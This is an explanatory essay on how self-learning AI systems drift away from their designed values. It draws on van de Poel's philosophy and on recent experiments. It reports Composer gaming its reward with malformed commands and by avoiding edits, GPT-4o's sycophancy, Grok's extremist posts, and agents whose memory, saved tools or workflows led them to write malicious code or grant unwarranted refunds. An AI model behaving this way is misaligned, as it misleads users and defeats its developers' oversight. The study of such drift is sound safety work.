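# Monitoring and redesigning the values of self-learning AI systems

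## Why a system's values might not stay as designed

The people who design an AI system usually decide before its release which values it should serve, such as safety, fairness or privacy. Some philosophers of technology, above all Ibo van de Poel of Delft University of Technology, argue that this decision cannot be final, because the system may adapt until it no longer serves those values, and the people it serves may come to value other things. These philosophers conclude that someone must monitor such systems, and redesign them where necessary, for as long as they are in use.

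The coding model Composer is an example of a system that changes while people's values stay the same. The software company Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from working programmers' sessions, turns the programmers' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and, if the results are good, releases the updated model to users.

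By Cursor's own measures, the cycle improved the model. More of its edits survived in users' code, and fewer users sent annoyed replies. But the cycle also produced two unwanted habits. Composer has to issue commands to do its work, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first threw away every training example with a malformed command. On a task the model was likely to fail, a malformed command therefore brought no penalty while a failed attempt lowered the reward, so training pushed the model towards malformed commands. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor could not penalize code that the model never wrote. It edited less and less, although nothing suggests that programmers had stopped wanting working code. The engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

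Energy supply shows the opposite problem, in which the system stays the same while people's values change. According to CORDIS's *Design for changing values*, a European Commission summary of a research project on value change, engineers designed many of today's energy and transport systems before sustainability was a central value, and societies now struggle to work it into them. Energy systems typically run for decades, so a power station may still supply the cheap, reliable electricity its builders wanted while people fault it for a lack of sustainability, which its builders hardly considered. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* adds the example of the internet, whose design lets it store information forever, although many people now want sensitive information about them to be forgotten.

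### Value-sensitive design

The best-known method for making technology serve moral values is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have developed since the 1980s, at first for computer systems. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes its three kinds of investigation. In conceptual work, designers clarify what the relevant values mean and how to trade them off. In empirical work, they find out whom the technology affects, including people who never use it, and what those people value. In technical work, they examine how existing technology helps or harms the values and how a new design could build them in. Friedman's group also listed thirteen values for information systems, including privacy, informed consent, courtesy and calmness. Designers then translate each value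 into requirements, which depend on how they understand the value. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) gives the example of a health app, which should collect little data and delete it after a time if privacy means secrecy, but needs screens where users can decide who sees what, and later change their minds, if privacy means control.

All this work comes early. Van den Hoven (2007) stated the underlying assumption that people can impart values to the things they make, especially when they reflect on the ethics in advance. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, objected that the literature had paid little attention to how values may change while people adopt and use a system, and van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, still found that existing approaches tend to treat values as static. This criticism fairly describes where the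 effort has gone, but it is less fair to the method itself, which lets designers repeat the three investigations as often as they like and includes techniques such as "multi-lifespan co-design".

Machine learning raises another problem, because even a careful designer cannot list everything the system will learn. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that wants a neural network to select tax returns for extra scrutiny, without bias against any group. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.) The designers can exclude ethnicity from the data, along with postal codes, which often reveal it, and they can check that the training examples are representative. The network may still select returns as if it followed a biased rule, although nobody wrote such a rule and nobody can find it by inspecting the network. Umbrello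 and van de Poel do not think the problem is hopeless, since the designers could train the network for fairness as well as for catching fraud. But that only makes bias less likely, and the tax office would have to keep checking the selections to know whether it had worked.

### Intended, embodied and realized values

In this debate, a value is something there is good reason to favour or protect, not just something people happen to want. Friedman and David Hendry define values more loosely, as the things people find important in life, particularly where ethics is concerned. Van de Poel points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, but this does not make discrimination valuable. So when designers ask stakeholders about their values, the answers are evidence that the designers still have to examine.

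Someone who calls a technology safe or fair may be describing the designers' aims, the design itself or the results. An intended value is one that the designers meant the system to serve. An embodied value is one that the system was designed to serve and, because of that design, does serve when people use it properly. A realized value is one that the system serves or harms in operation.

The values designers intend, the values an artifact embodies, and the effects of its use can differ. A sea dike protects people from floods because engineers designed it to, so it embodies safety. Someone can kill with a bread knife, but the knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being, even though its designers intended it to serve that value, because it fails to do so even when used properly.

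Embodied value is the most useful of the three notions for judging a system because it depends on the system itself. Intended value depends on the makers' hopes, and realized value depends partly on luck and misuse. For example, one crash in freak conditions does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe by design. Testers can also look for an embodied value before release by using a prototype as its makers intend and checking whether it serves that value. The distinction also shows whether to change how people use a system, as when they misuse a sound design, or to change the design itself, as with the pacemaker.

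The same terms apply to a sociotechnical system, which consists of technology, the people who use and run it, and the institutions (rules) those people follow. For example, an electricity grid needs operators, customers and rules for sharing the load as well as cables and turbines.

### Four ways a system can change after release

A deployed AI system's effect on a value can change for four reasons, all of which occur in current products: its weights change in use, its maker replaces it with a retrained version, the material around its fixed weights changes, or the world around it changes.

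Recommendation systems are the established example of weights that change in use. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that keeps training after deployment. The system logs users' actions, such as clicks and likes, pairs each with a record of the circumstances, and trains on the pairs as they arrive. Every few minutes it copies the newly changed parts of the model to the servers that answer users. Composer works on the same principle, but more slowly.

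It is still unusual for a language model to keep learning after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the main drawback as lost certification rather than computing. A released model gathers benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those documents describe a model that is no longer running. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls the problem one of trust, and guesses that continual updating will take hold first in high-volume work with clear feedback, a description that fits coding well.

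Most chatbots change when their developer replaces one version with another. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy throughout, so the intended value had not changed. Redesign can therefore cause problems as well as fix them, since this update was a deliberate attempt to improve the model. Replacing a model and letting it learn in use also overlap, because users' reactions shaped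 both GPT-4o and Composer. The two cases differ mainly in pace and in how much human review each new version gets.

A developer can replace a model without notice. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran conversations between chatbots and a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared their results with an earlier benchmark. In August 2025, one version of ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful ones. In October, under the same model name, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar margin. The comparison covers only fourteen scenarios, but GPT-4o behaved about the same in both rounds, so a quirk of the testing is a less likely explanation. Outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI had swapped the model or changed its instructions.

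Changing a system's instructions can be enough to change its behavior, even if its weights stay the same. Late on July 7, 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought some discarded instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Grok began to post extremist statements and that the update stayed live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* says that xAI blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot, and not the underlying language model. If xAI's diagnosis is right, the same weights produced acceptable posts before the update and extremist ones after it. Memory can have a similar but milder effect. OpenAI found that stored information about a user sometimes made sycophancy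 worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The document collections and software tools that a system uses can also change while its weights stay fixed.

Finally, a product can have new effects even if it hasn't changed. Van de Poel's example is the rebound effect. An appliance that uses less energy is cheaper to run, so people run it more, and the energy saving may disappear. Similarly, OpenAI observed in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users does limited harm when they want a cover letter polished, but more when they are deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. This also shows a weakness in the notion of embodied value, which depends on proper use. The proper use of a general-purpose chatbot is less clear than that of a bread knife, because users help determine it after release.

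### Drift and value change

Researchers use the word "drift" for different things. Liu and colleagues use "concept drift" to mean that the data change because users' interests change, sometimes from one minute to the next. Kaplan (2026) uses "drift" in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to mean a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Kaplan's usage is more helpful here, so we use "drift" to mean a change over time in how a system behaves with respect to a value.

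*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple measure of behavioural change between one version of a system and the next:

$$D = \frac{\text{test requests whose type of outcome changed}}{\text{all test requests}}$$

The type of outcome is what the system does with a request, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a human. If 30 of 1,000 requests get a different type of outcome after an update, $D$ is 0.03. This doesn't prove the update was harmful, since it may have corrected 30 mistakes. $D$ also ignores what an answer contains, so the system's behavior can change while $D$ stays at zero. $D$ would probably have been low in April 2025, when GPT-4o still answered people but the problem was what it told them.

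Value change, by contrast, is a change over time in the values people or societies hold, or in how they rank or understand them. For example, car design once concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, but van der Weij and colleagues note that the emphasis has gradually shifted towards cyclists and pedestrians. The older cars themselves have not drifted. Not every change in people is a value change. A user who loses interest in cooking videos and takes up football probably still has the same values. The definition also leaves open whether a change is for the better. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) treats that question separately from why the change happened.

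Drift and value change call for different responses. After drift, the old standard still holds, so going back to an earlier version may be enough. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and the full rollback took about a day. After value change, no earlier version is worth restoring. Someone has to decide whether the system should include the new value and, if so, design for it. A rise in complaints is not enough to tell which of the two has happened.

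## When a system stops serving the values it was designed for

Drift sometimes goes so far that a system loses a value altogether. Van de Poel named this "disembodiment" in 2020 and restates the definition in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023). An AI system that originally embodied a value V disembodies it if the system "adapts itself in such a way that it is no longer conducive to V". Being conducive to a value means promoting or respecting it under normal circumstances.

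Van de Poel first applied the definition to artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that take over tasks from people. He later applied it to whole AI systems, which include the people and rules around those agents.

### Autonomy, interactivity and adaptivity

Few machines can adapt in the required sense. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) distinguishes three abilities. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns at walls is interactive, and if it also starts its rounds on a timer, it is autonomous. It is adaptable only if it can change its rules, for instance by learning to avoid a room where its owner keeps switching it off.

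Van de Poel uses the words a little differently. He calls an agent autonomous if it can adapt its own behaviour without human interference, so his definition of autonomy already includes adaptation. He calls it interactive if it acts on its surroundings and picks up signals from them. An agent with both properties is adaptive, because it can adjust how it works in response to those signals. Floridi and Sanders's version is more useful here because it allows for autonomous machines that do not adapt, like the simple vacuum cleaner, which acts alone and reacts to walls but always follows the same rules. Such a machine can clean badly or break down, but it cannot disembody the values it was designed for.

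Most large language models seem to be in the same position, because their weights stay fixed after release. This is a serious objection to van de Poel's claim that the three properties set AI systems apart from other technology, especially since he also counts rule-based programs as AI, and many of those never learn.

One reply is that the model is only part of a chatbot. Floridi and Sanders hold that what counts as adaptable depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) separates the user's view of an agent from the designer's, and asks whether the agent can modify the table of rules that controls it. A chatbot with fixed weights and a growing memory can modify its memory but not its weights. An engineer who looks only at the weights sees no change, while a user may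 get a different answer to the same question because of something the chatbot stored last week. Such changes in memory are enough for disembodiment in principle, and OpenAI found that stored information sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Another reply is to count the developer as part of the system. If OpenAI's staff and training process were part of ChatGPT, the sycophantic update to GPT-4o would be a case of the system adapting itself. But then a bridge would also adapt itself whenever engineers repaired it, and the definition would no longer distinguish a system that changed on its own from one that somebody changed for the worse. It seems better to keep the narrow meaning and accept that disembodiment is not the main danger with most chatbots. Composer is an intermediate case, because it learns from users' reactions but engineers choose the rewards and test each version.

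### Why adaptive systems need watching

Van de Poel's argument for monitoring and redesign has five steps:

1. The properties of an adaptive system depend on its history as well as on its design and current use.
2. Nobody can fully foresee that history.
3. The system may therefore lose a value that it once embodied.
4. If a system harms a value systematically, the people responsible for it acquire a duty to redesign it.
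5. So someone must monitor the system while it is in use, and redesign it where necessary.

A self-learning system's behavior depends on its history as well as its design. If a company released two copies of a self-learning recommender in two countries on the same day, the copies would soon recommend different things. Van de Poel grants that older systems, such as electricity grids, also acquire properties over the years, but he claims that AI systems are more likely to develop in ways that nobody intended.

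To explain why nobody can foresee all of this, he distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. The first is a lack of care, as when designers could have anticipated a harm but did not try. The second is ignorance, when they could not reasonably have known. The third is indeterminacy, when the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet or on choices that other people have still to make. More research can reduce ignorance but not indeterminacy. For example, the designers of a recommender cannot know in spring what its users will click on in autumn, because the users have not decided yet.

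Van de Poel sees value-sensitive design as a way of taking more care. It should prevent many harms, but much of the ignorance and all of the indeterminacy will remain. He admits that the three causes are hard to tell apart in practice. After an accident, people may disagree about whether the designers should have foreseen it, and beforehand it may be unclear whether an outcome is undetermined or only unknown.

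He adds that if designers could predict how a system would evolve, they would have no need to make it self-learning. But designers who cannot predict how a system will develop may still know some limits on what it can become. A company may use a self-learning spam filter because it cannot predict next year's spam, and still be sure that the filter will never transfer money, since it can only mark a message as spam or let it through. To conclude that a value is at risk, one has to show that the unpredictable part of the system's development could affect that value. This is easy to show for fairness in the case of the spam filter, which might learn to block messages from people with foreign names. Even then, the argument shows only that a loss is possible, and finding out how common such losses are requires measuring drift in real systems.

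### The tax-fraud detector

Umbrello and van de Poel's imaginary tax office shows how a system might lose the values it was designed for. The inputs to the office's neural network could include the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion of fraud, and personal details such as age. Hidden units combine these inputs, and a single output indicates whether a return needs extra scrutiny. The office could train the network to imitate experienced officials, in which case it may copy their prejudices. Or it could train the network on which of the selected returns turned out to be fraudulent, so that it learns to find more like them.

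Removing ethnicity and postal codes from the inputs leaves other traces of ethnicity. Suppose that people from one immigrant group tend to be young, to have several employers and to claim an exemption for supporting relatives. Each of these traits is common in the rest of the population, so nobody would think to remove it from the inputs. But the network's hidden units can combine all three, and the combination may identify the group quite well. Umbrello and van de Poel call such a bias emergent, because no designer intended or foresaw it, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it.

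Learning from results can make matters worse. Suppose 5% of returns are fraudulent in both this group and another, and the office checks 600 returns from the first and 400 from the second. It finds 30 frauds in the first group and 20 in the second. A network that learned from the number of frauds rather than the rate would associate the first group with 60% of all known fraud. If it then selected more returns from that group, the office would find more fraud there, which would seem to confirm the choice. A good designer would know about this trap and avoid it, perhaps by also checking some returns at random, but would have difficulty avoiding traps they did not know about.

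The network has disembodied freedom from bias if it was fair at release and became biased by learning from its own selections. If it was already biased at release, it never embodied that value, and it resembles the badly designed pacemaker. The office can tell which happened only if it measured the network's fairness at release.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a real system of this kind. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a model with a self-learning component to give every application for childcare benefit a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the model gave them no reasons for a score. In the wider scandal, which the model only partly caused, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

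This case is weaker evidence for disembodiment than it looks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, so the bias did not have to emerge through learning, and the model had never embodied equal treatment. The authorities' secrecy about the model was enough to hide the bias, even without a hidden pattern in the weights. The Dutch Data Protection Authority did not establish that nationality played a role until July 2020. The scandal does support the need for somebody outside the organisation to be able to inspect the system.

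### The duty to redesign

Van de Poel arrives at the duty to redesign through a hypothetical case that poses a problem for his own account of embodied values. A recommender system designed to serve its customers regularly draws them into echo chambers, where they hear mostly opinions they already share and falsehoods go unchallenged. Because nobody designed it to do that, it does not embody untruth by his definition, which seems too lenient. He could drop the condition that someone must have designed for a value, but then he would have to say that a bread knife embodies killing.

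He argues instead that the designers cannot keep excusing the harm as unintended. When it occurs systematically, they eventually become obliged to aim at the opposite value and redesign the system. Until they do, the system fails to embody a value that it ought to embody. His three causes of unintended consequences help explain why repetition matters. At first the designers may have been ignorant through no fault of their own, but once the harm has recurred often enough, they know about it, and leaving the system unchanged becomes a lack of care.

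Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that designers cannot escape responsibility for a system's behaviour by saying that it has changed itself too much. They hold that a designer bears full responsibility for an agent that cannot modify its own rules, and keeps a strong moral responsibility even for one that can modify all of them. This is plausible, since the designer also chose to let the agent rewrite its rules. It is less clear who "the designer" is when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a public office runs the product.

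The duty also has no clear threshold. Van de Poel says it arises "at some point", but doesn't say how often a harm must recur or how bad it must be. Waiting for a pattern would be a mistake when the harm is irreversible. For example, the operator of a nuclear power station should change the design after a single meltdown.

A duty to redesign a system also does not by itself establish a duty to monitor it. If the duty to redesign begins only when people know that harm is recurring, a company could avoid it by not monitoring the system. Van de Poel's discussion of ignorance supplies the missing premise that whoever releases an adaptive system knows in advance that it may change in ways they cannot predict. Releasing such a system without monitoring it is therefore careless, whether or not harm follows.

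### How much the definition covers

The definition of disembodiment fits best when a system adapts and permanently loses a value. The tax detector that was fair at release and later learned a bias meets all the conditions. But someone still has to decide how much unfairness counts as a loss, because the definition is all-or-nothing and a learned bias may grow gradually.

A system can also stop serving a value without changing. If the sea rises, an old dike may no longer protect the people behind it. One could say that the dike still embodies safety, because it would work under the conditions that were normal when engineers built it. One could also take today's sea level as normal and say that it no longer does. In both cases, the dike has not disembodied safety, because it has not adapted itself.

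Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that may have had a similar problem. The model used fifteen characteristics to select welfare applications for investigation, and none referred explicitly to gender or ethnic background. But when the city tested it on past applications, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city changed the weight of different cases in the training data and retrained the model, which nearly closed the gap.

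From June to August 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city shelved the project that November. Judging by Lighthouse Reports' account, the model did not keep learning during the pilot, and the reversal is hard to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the earlier data may have made the model look fairer than it was. Neither possibility counts as disembodiment, because in the first case the model had not adapted itself, and in the second it had never embodied fairness.

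Amsterdam's experience also shows that people need to agree on what "fair" means before they can judge whether a system is no longer fair. The city wanted its model to wrongly flag the same share of every group. By that standard, the first model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship, because it wrongly flagged 17.7% of them and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. Among the people it flagged, however, the model was wrong about 39.6% of Dutch citizens and 33.3% of the others, which suggests a bias against Dutch citizens.

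Adaptation can also lead a system to support a value it was not designed for. Suppose a music recommender learns that people listen longer when it plays songs from their own region, and local musicians start to earn a living from it. The system now supports local culture. It has not lost any value it embodied, so no disembodiment has occurred, but it does not embody the new value either, because nobody designed it to. If the company notices the effect and redesigns the system to protect it, the system then embodies that value. The echo-chamber recommender also has an unintended effect, but a harmful one. It may never have embodied the value it damages, so the duty to redesign extends well beyond cases of disembodiment.

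Temporary lapses are the hardest to classify, because the definition doesn't specify a period of time. Suppose a news recommender updates itself every few minutes. One evening a hoax spreads, readers click on it, and the system learns to promote it. By morning, readers' complaints have trained the system to stop. If such evenings are rare, they are not normal circumstances, and the system never disembodied truthfulness. If they happen every week, it is unclear whether the system keeps losing the value or never had it.

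The recovery also raises a problem, because embodied values depend on design. If the designers built the recommender to learn from complaints, they can take some credit for the correction. If it recovered only because readers moved on to another story, it serves truthfulness again by luck and does not embody it. The definition doesn't specify how serious a lapse may be or how long it may last, so anyone who monitors such a system has to set those limits.

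### Restricting adaptation instead

Van de Poel says that designers who want to avoid disembodiment can either restrict how an agent adapts, or monitor it and redesign it when necessary. Amnesty International calls for a ban on algorithms that keep learning after deployment in public-sector decisions that have legal effect, affect people's rights and freedoms, or have a major impact on society. It argues that government decisions must be verifiable and predictable, but a system that keeps adapting may eventually make decisions in a way no human understands.

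This is an attractive option for a tax office, which could train a network, test it, freeze it for a year and then replace it with a tested successor. The network would be slower to catch new kinds of fraud, but it would remain the one the office had tested and would apply the same rules to everyone all year. But freezing prevents only the losses that come from adaptation. Amsterdam's model produced a new bias, apparently without learning while in use, and a ban on self-learning would not have removed citizenship from the childcare model's inputs. Amnesty International asks for a separate ban on using nationality and ethnicity in such scores.

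Designers can also partly restrict adaptation, by fixing some rules and letting the rest of the system learn. Van de Poel gives the example of a chain saw that runs only while the user presses both the rear handle and a switch above it, which makes it much harder for users to saw off their own hand. A tax office might similarly block any update that widened the gap in wrong selections between groups beyond a fixed margin. But the office could protect only values that it had thought of in advance and knew how to measure, and it would have to keep measuring them, so restricting the system would also involve monitoring it.

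Machine ethics is a more ambitious idea that aims to give the system its own moral reasoning so that it stays within bounds without human supervision. Van de Poel objects that artificial moral intelligence is a long way off, but this is less convincing now that language models can discuss moral dilemmas fluently. He also objects, more convincingly, that a system complex enough to supervise itself has more parts that can interact in unexpected ways, so it may have more unintended consequences.

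He also warns against restricting people's room to intervene in a self-learning system. He calls this room human indeterminacy and the unpredictability of a learning algorithm technical indeterminacy. Engineers often try to reduce both, and he agrees that a chain saw should leave its users little room. For a self-learning system, he would fix only a few constraints on how it may change, such as that people can reverse the changes, and otherwise leave room for intervention. Anyone who can correct a system can also misuse it, but if nobody can alter it, its mistakes will remain along with its values.

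## How far deployed and self-improving systems have been found to drift

Researchers measure how often adaptive systems lose values by testing a system, letting it adapt and testing it again. Most of this research dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns agents, here meaning language models that act through software, for instance by editing files or sending emails. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for unwanted changes in four parts of an agent: its model's weights, its memory, the tools it writes for itself, and its workflow (the steps it goes through to produce an answer).

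### Self-training

Some models generate their own training data. In a method called Absolute Zero, a single model invents programming puzzles and then solves them, while a computer checks the solutions by running the code. Shao and colleagues tested models with 7 and 14 billion weights before and after this training, using sets of harmful requests such as the 400 in the HarmBench benchmark. Every model responded safely less often after training. The researchers also trained two of the models for 200 steps, testing them every ten. Safety declined gradually, so no single update caused the decline.

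Safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering out harmful examples would not have prevented the decline. This may be because developers usually add safety training late and it has only a shallow effect on the model, which later training easily undoes.

Several of these models were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, so their results are weak evidence of lost values. Two other agents provide a better test. One started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and became less safe after training on planning tasks that it had generated. The other, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising the kinds of step at which it recently failed. It refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites before this practice, but afterwards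 it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

### Memory

An agent's behavior can also change while its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent solves programming problems and writes down strategies for later use. Shao and colleagues ran it on a large coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and let it collect strategies from ordinary programming problems over three rounds. They then asked it for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced what was asked rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it failed at more than half of the requests it no longer refused.

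Records of past success can mislead an agent in a different way. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of an agent's actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the ratings it received, and followed each with a new request. Where refunds had earned high ratings, the service agent offered them to customers who had not asked for them. A medical agent whose reassuring answers had been rated highly told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models put past ratings ahead of the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the history.

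Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the experiment shows the effect of a misleading memory but not how often an agent would acquire one. They therefore also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the exact timing is uncertain. Still, a monthly test would catch the slow decline of a self-trained model but could miss a sudden change like this for weeks.

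In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on eleven newer models, with ten cases in each field. In customer service, ten of the models gave almost no unsafe responses without a memory, but gave them in 90% or 100% of cases with one. In finance, the rates for the same ten models ranged from 0% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without a memory. The sales results are harder to interpret because the other ten models behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases even without a memory, so much of their unsafe behaviour with one can't be attributed to it.

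These two experiments also allow a rough comparison between releases. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the models affected by a misleading history in 2025, while its successor was completely unaffected. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best in the 2025 test, but GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in an average of 62.5% of cases in 2026. The earlier test found no unsafe behaviour without a memory, so the cases or the scoring must have differed somewhat, and the figures do not establish a trend. They do suggest that a memory that is harmless with one model can be harmful with another. A company that replaces an agent's model but keeps its memory should therefore test the two together.

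An agent's experiences can also make it safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an agent rewrite the file containing its own standing instructions. The researchers took a file that one agent had rewritten, gave it to four models, and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. All four followed the hidden instructions on fewer pages than before. Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 16 pages to 10, while two other models improved by only one page. A likely reason is that 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety, so agents on a network where other topics were popular might have learned something else.

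### Tools and workflows

Agents can write small programs, or tools, and save them for later use. To test the risk in this, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second, a careless solution could do damage. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In a further example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer data, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

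Liu and colleagues found lower rates of unsafe tool reuse in newer models, between 24% and 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every misleading memory, reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases, so a model that resists one kind of drift may still be prone to another. The researchers report a rate of zero before the agents could save tools, but this baseline means little because they counted only reuse of saved tools. A more informative comparison would give the second task to an agent with no saved tools and count how often it wrote an equally careless program from scratch.

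The workflow experiment has a proper baseline. A program called AFlow searched over 20 rounds for a workflow that solved more programming problems. It began with a single step that produced an answer, and ended with a workflow that produced three answers independently and combined them. The share of requests for malicious code that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing about the new workflow looks dangerous. Refusals fell because the combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer. If one draft merely imitated an attack and another contained working code, it could choose the working code. Nobody had written a rule that caused the harm, as with the hidden bias in the imaginary tax office's network.

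Shao and colleagues tried simple corrections for several of these problems. They gave a self-trained model some extra safety training, told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, and added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the combining step.

| What had changed | Measure | Originally | After adaptation | After correction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
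| Notes from programming work | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| History of ratings | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

All the corrections helped, but none restored the original behaviour. Liu and colleagues had similar difficulty with written reminders. In sales, a reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses from 100% to zero, but in customer service it made no difference. Two other models did worse in sales with the reminder, though only by two cases in ten. Apart from the extra safety training, these corrections were only a few words in a prompt, so their failure does not show that more thorough redesign would fail.

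### Training for a new task

Fully self-improving agents are still less common than models that a developer retrains for a particular job. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines how such retraining affects behaviour unrelated to the job. The researchers trained four small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics and programming. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts the problems itself and earns a reward when its answer passes an automatic check.

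The researchers measured 15 aspects of each model's behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery, stereotyping and willingness to accept shutdown, which gave them 60 comparisons with the original models. Scores moved up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 points after reinforcement learning. The largest fall after supervised fine-tuning was 26 points, and the largest rise was 18.44. The researchers treated differences of less than five points as negligible. By that standard, 18 of the 60 scores had clearly changed after supervised fine-tuning, compared with three after reinforcement learning.

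Supervised fine-tuning improved 28 scores and worsened 30, so an overall safety score could have stayed level while individual values changed considerably. In some models, flattery increased early in training and then partly subsided, while one model's ability to follow instructions kept falling, from 7 points below its original score at the first check to nearly 12 points below at the last. Stopping training early would have limited the decline in following instructions but could have left flattery at its worst.

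A common way to limit such changes is KL-regularization, which penalizes a model for moving away from its original version:

$$\text{loss} = \text{imitation error} + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{original model})$$

Training minimizes the loss. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when both models give every possible next word the same probability, and it grows as their predictions diverge. The developer chooses $\beta$, the weight of this penalty. On two of the models, Elcock and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points. But the penalty reduced welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. If the original model stereotypes people and the new training reduces this, the penalty works against that improvement. Preserving the old model's faults would be a particular drawback after a value change.

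The good result for reinforcement learning may not extend to systems that learn from people's reactions. Flattering the user does not help a model that is rewarded for correct mathematical answers. But when the reward depends partly on whether users are pleased, as it did for GPT-4o and Composer, the model can get more reward by changing how it treats them.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models acquire their positions on controversial subjects. They asked four models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, at intervals throughout training. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic. A shift in these positions can show that training has changed how a model weighs values, though the positions themselves are not values in the sense used here.

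Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and it came early. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, almost all of it in the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer barely rose, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither collection was designed to teach a view on immigration, but about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, and the models shifted accordingly.

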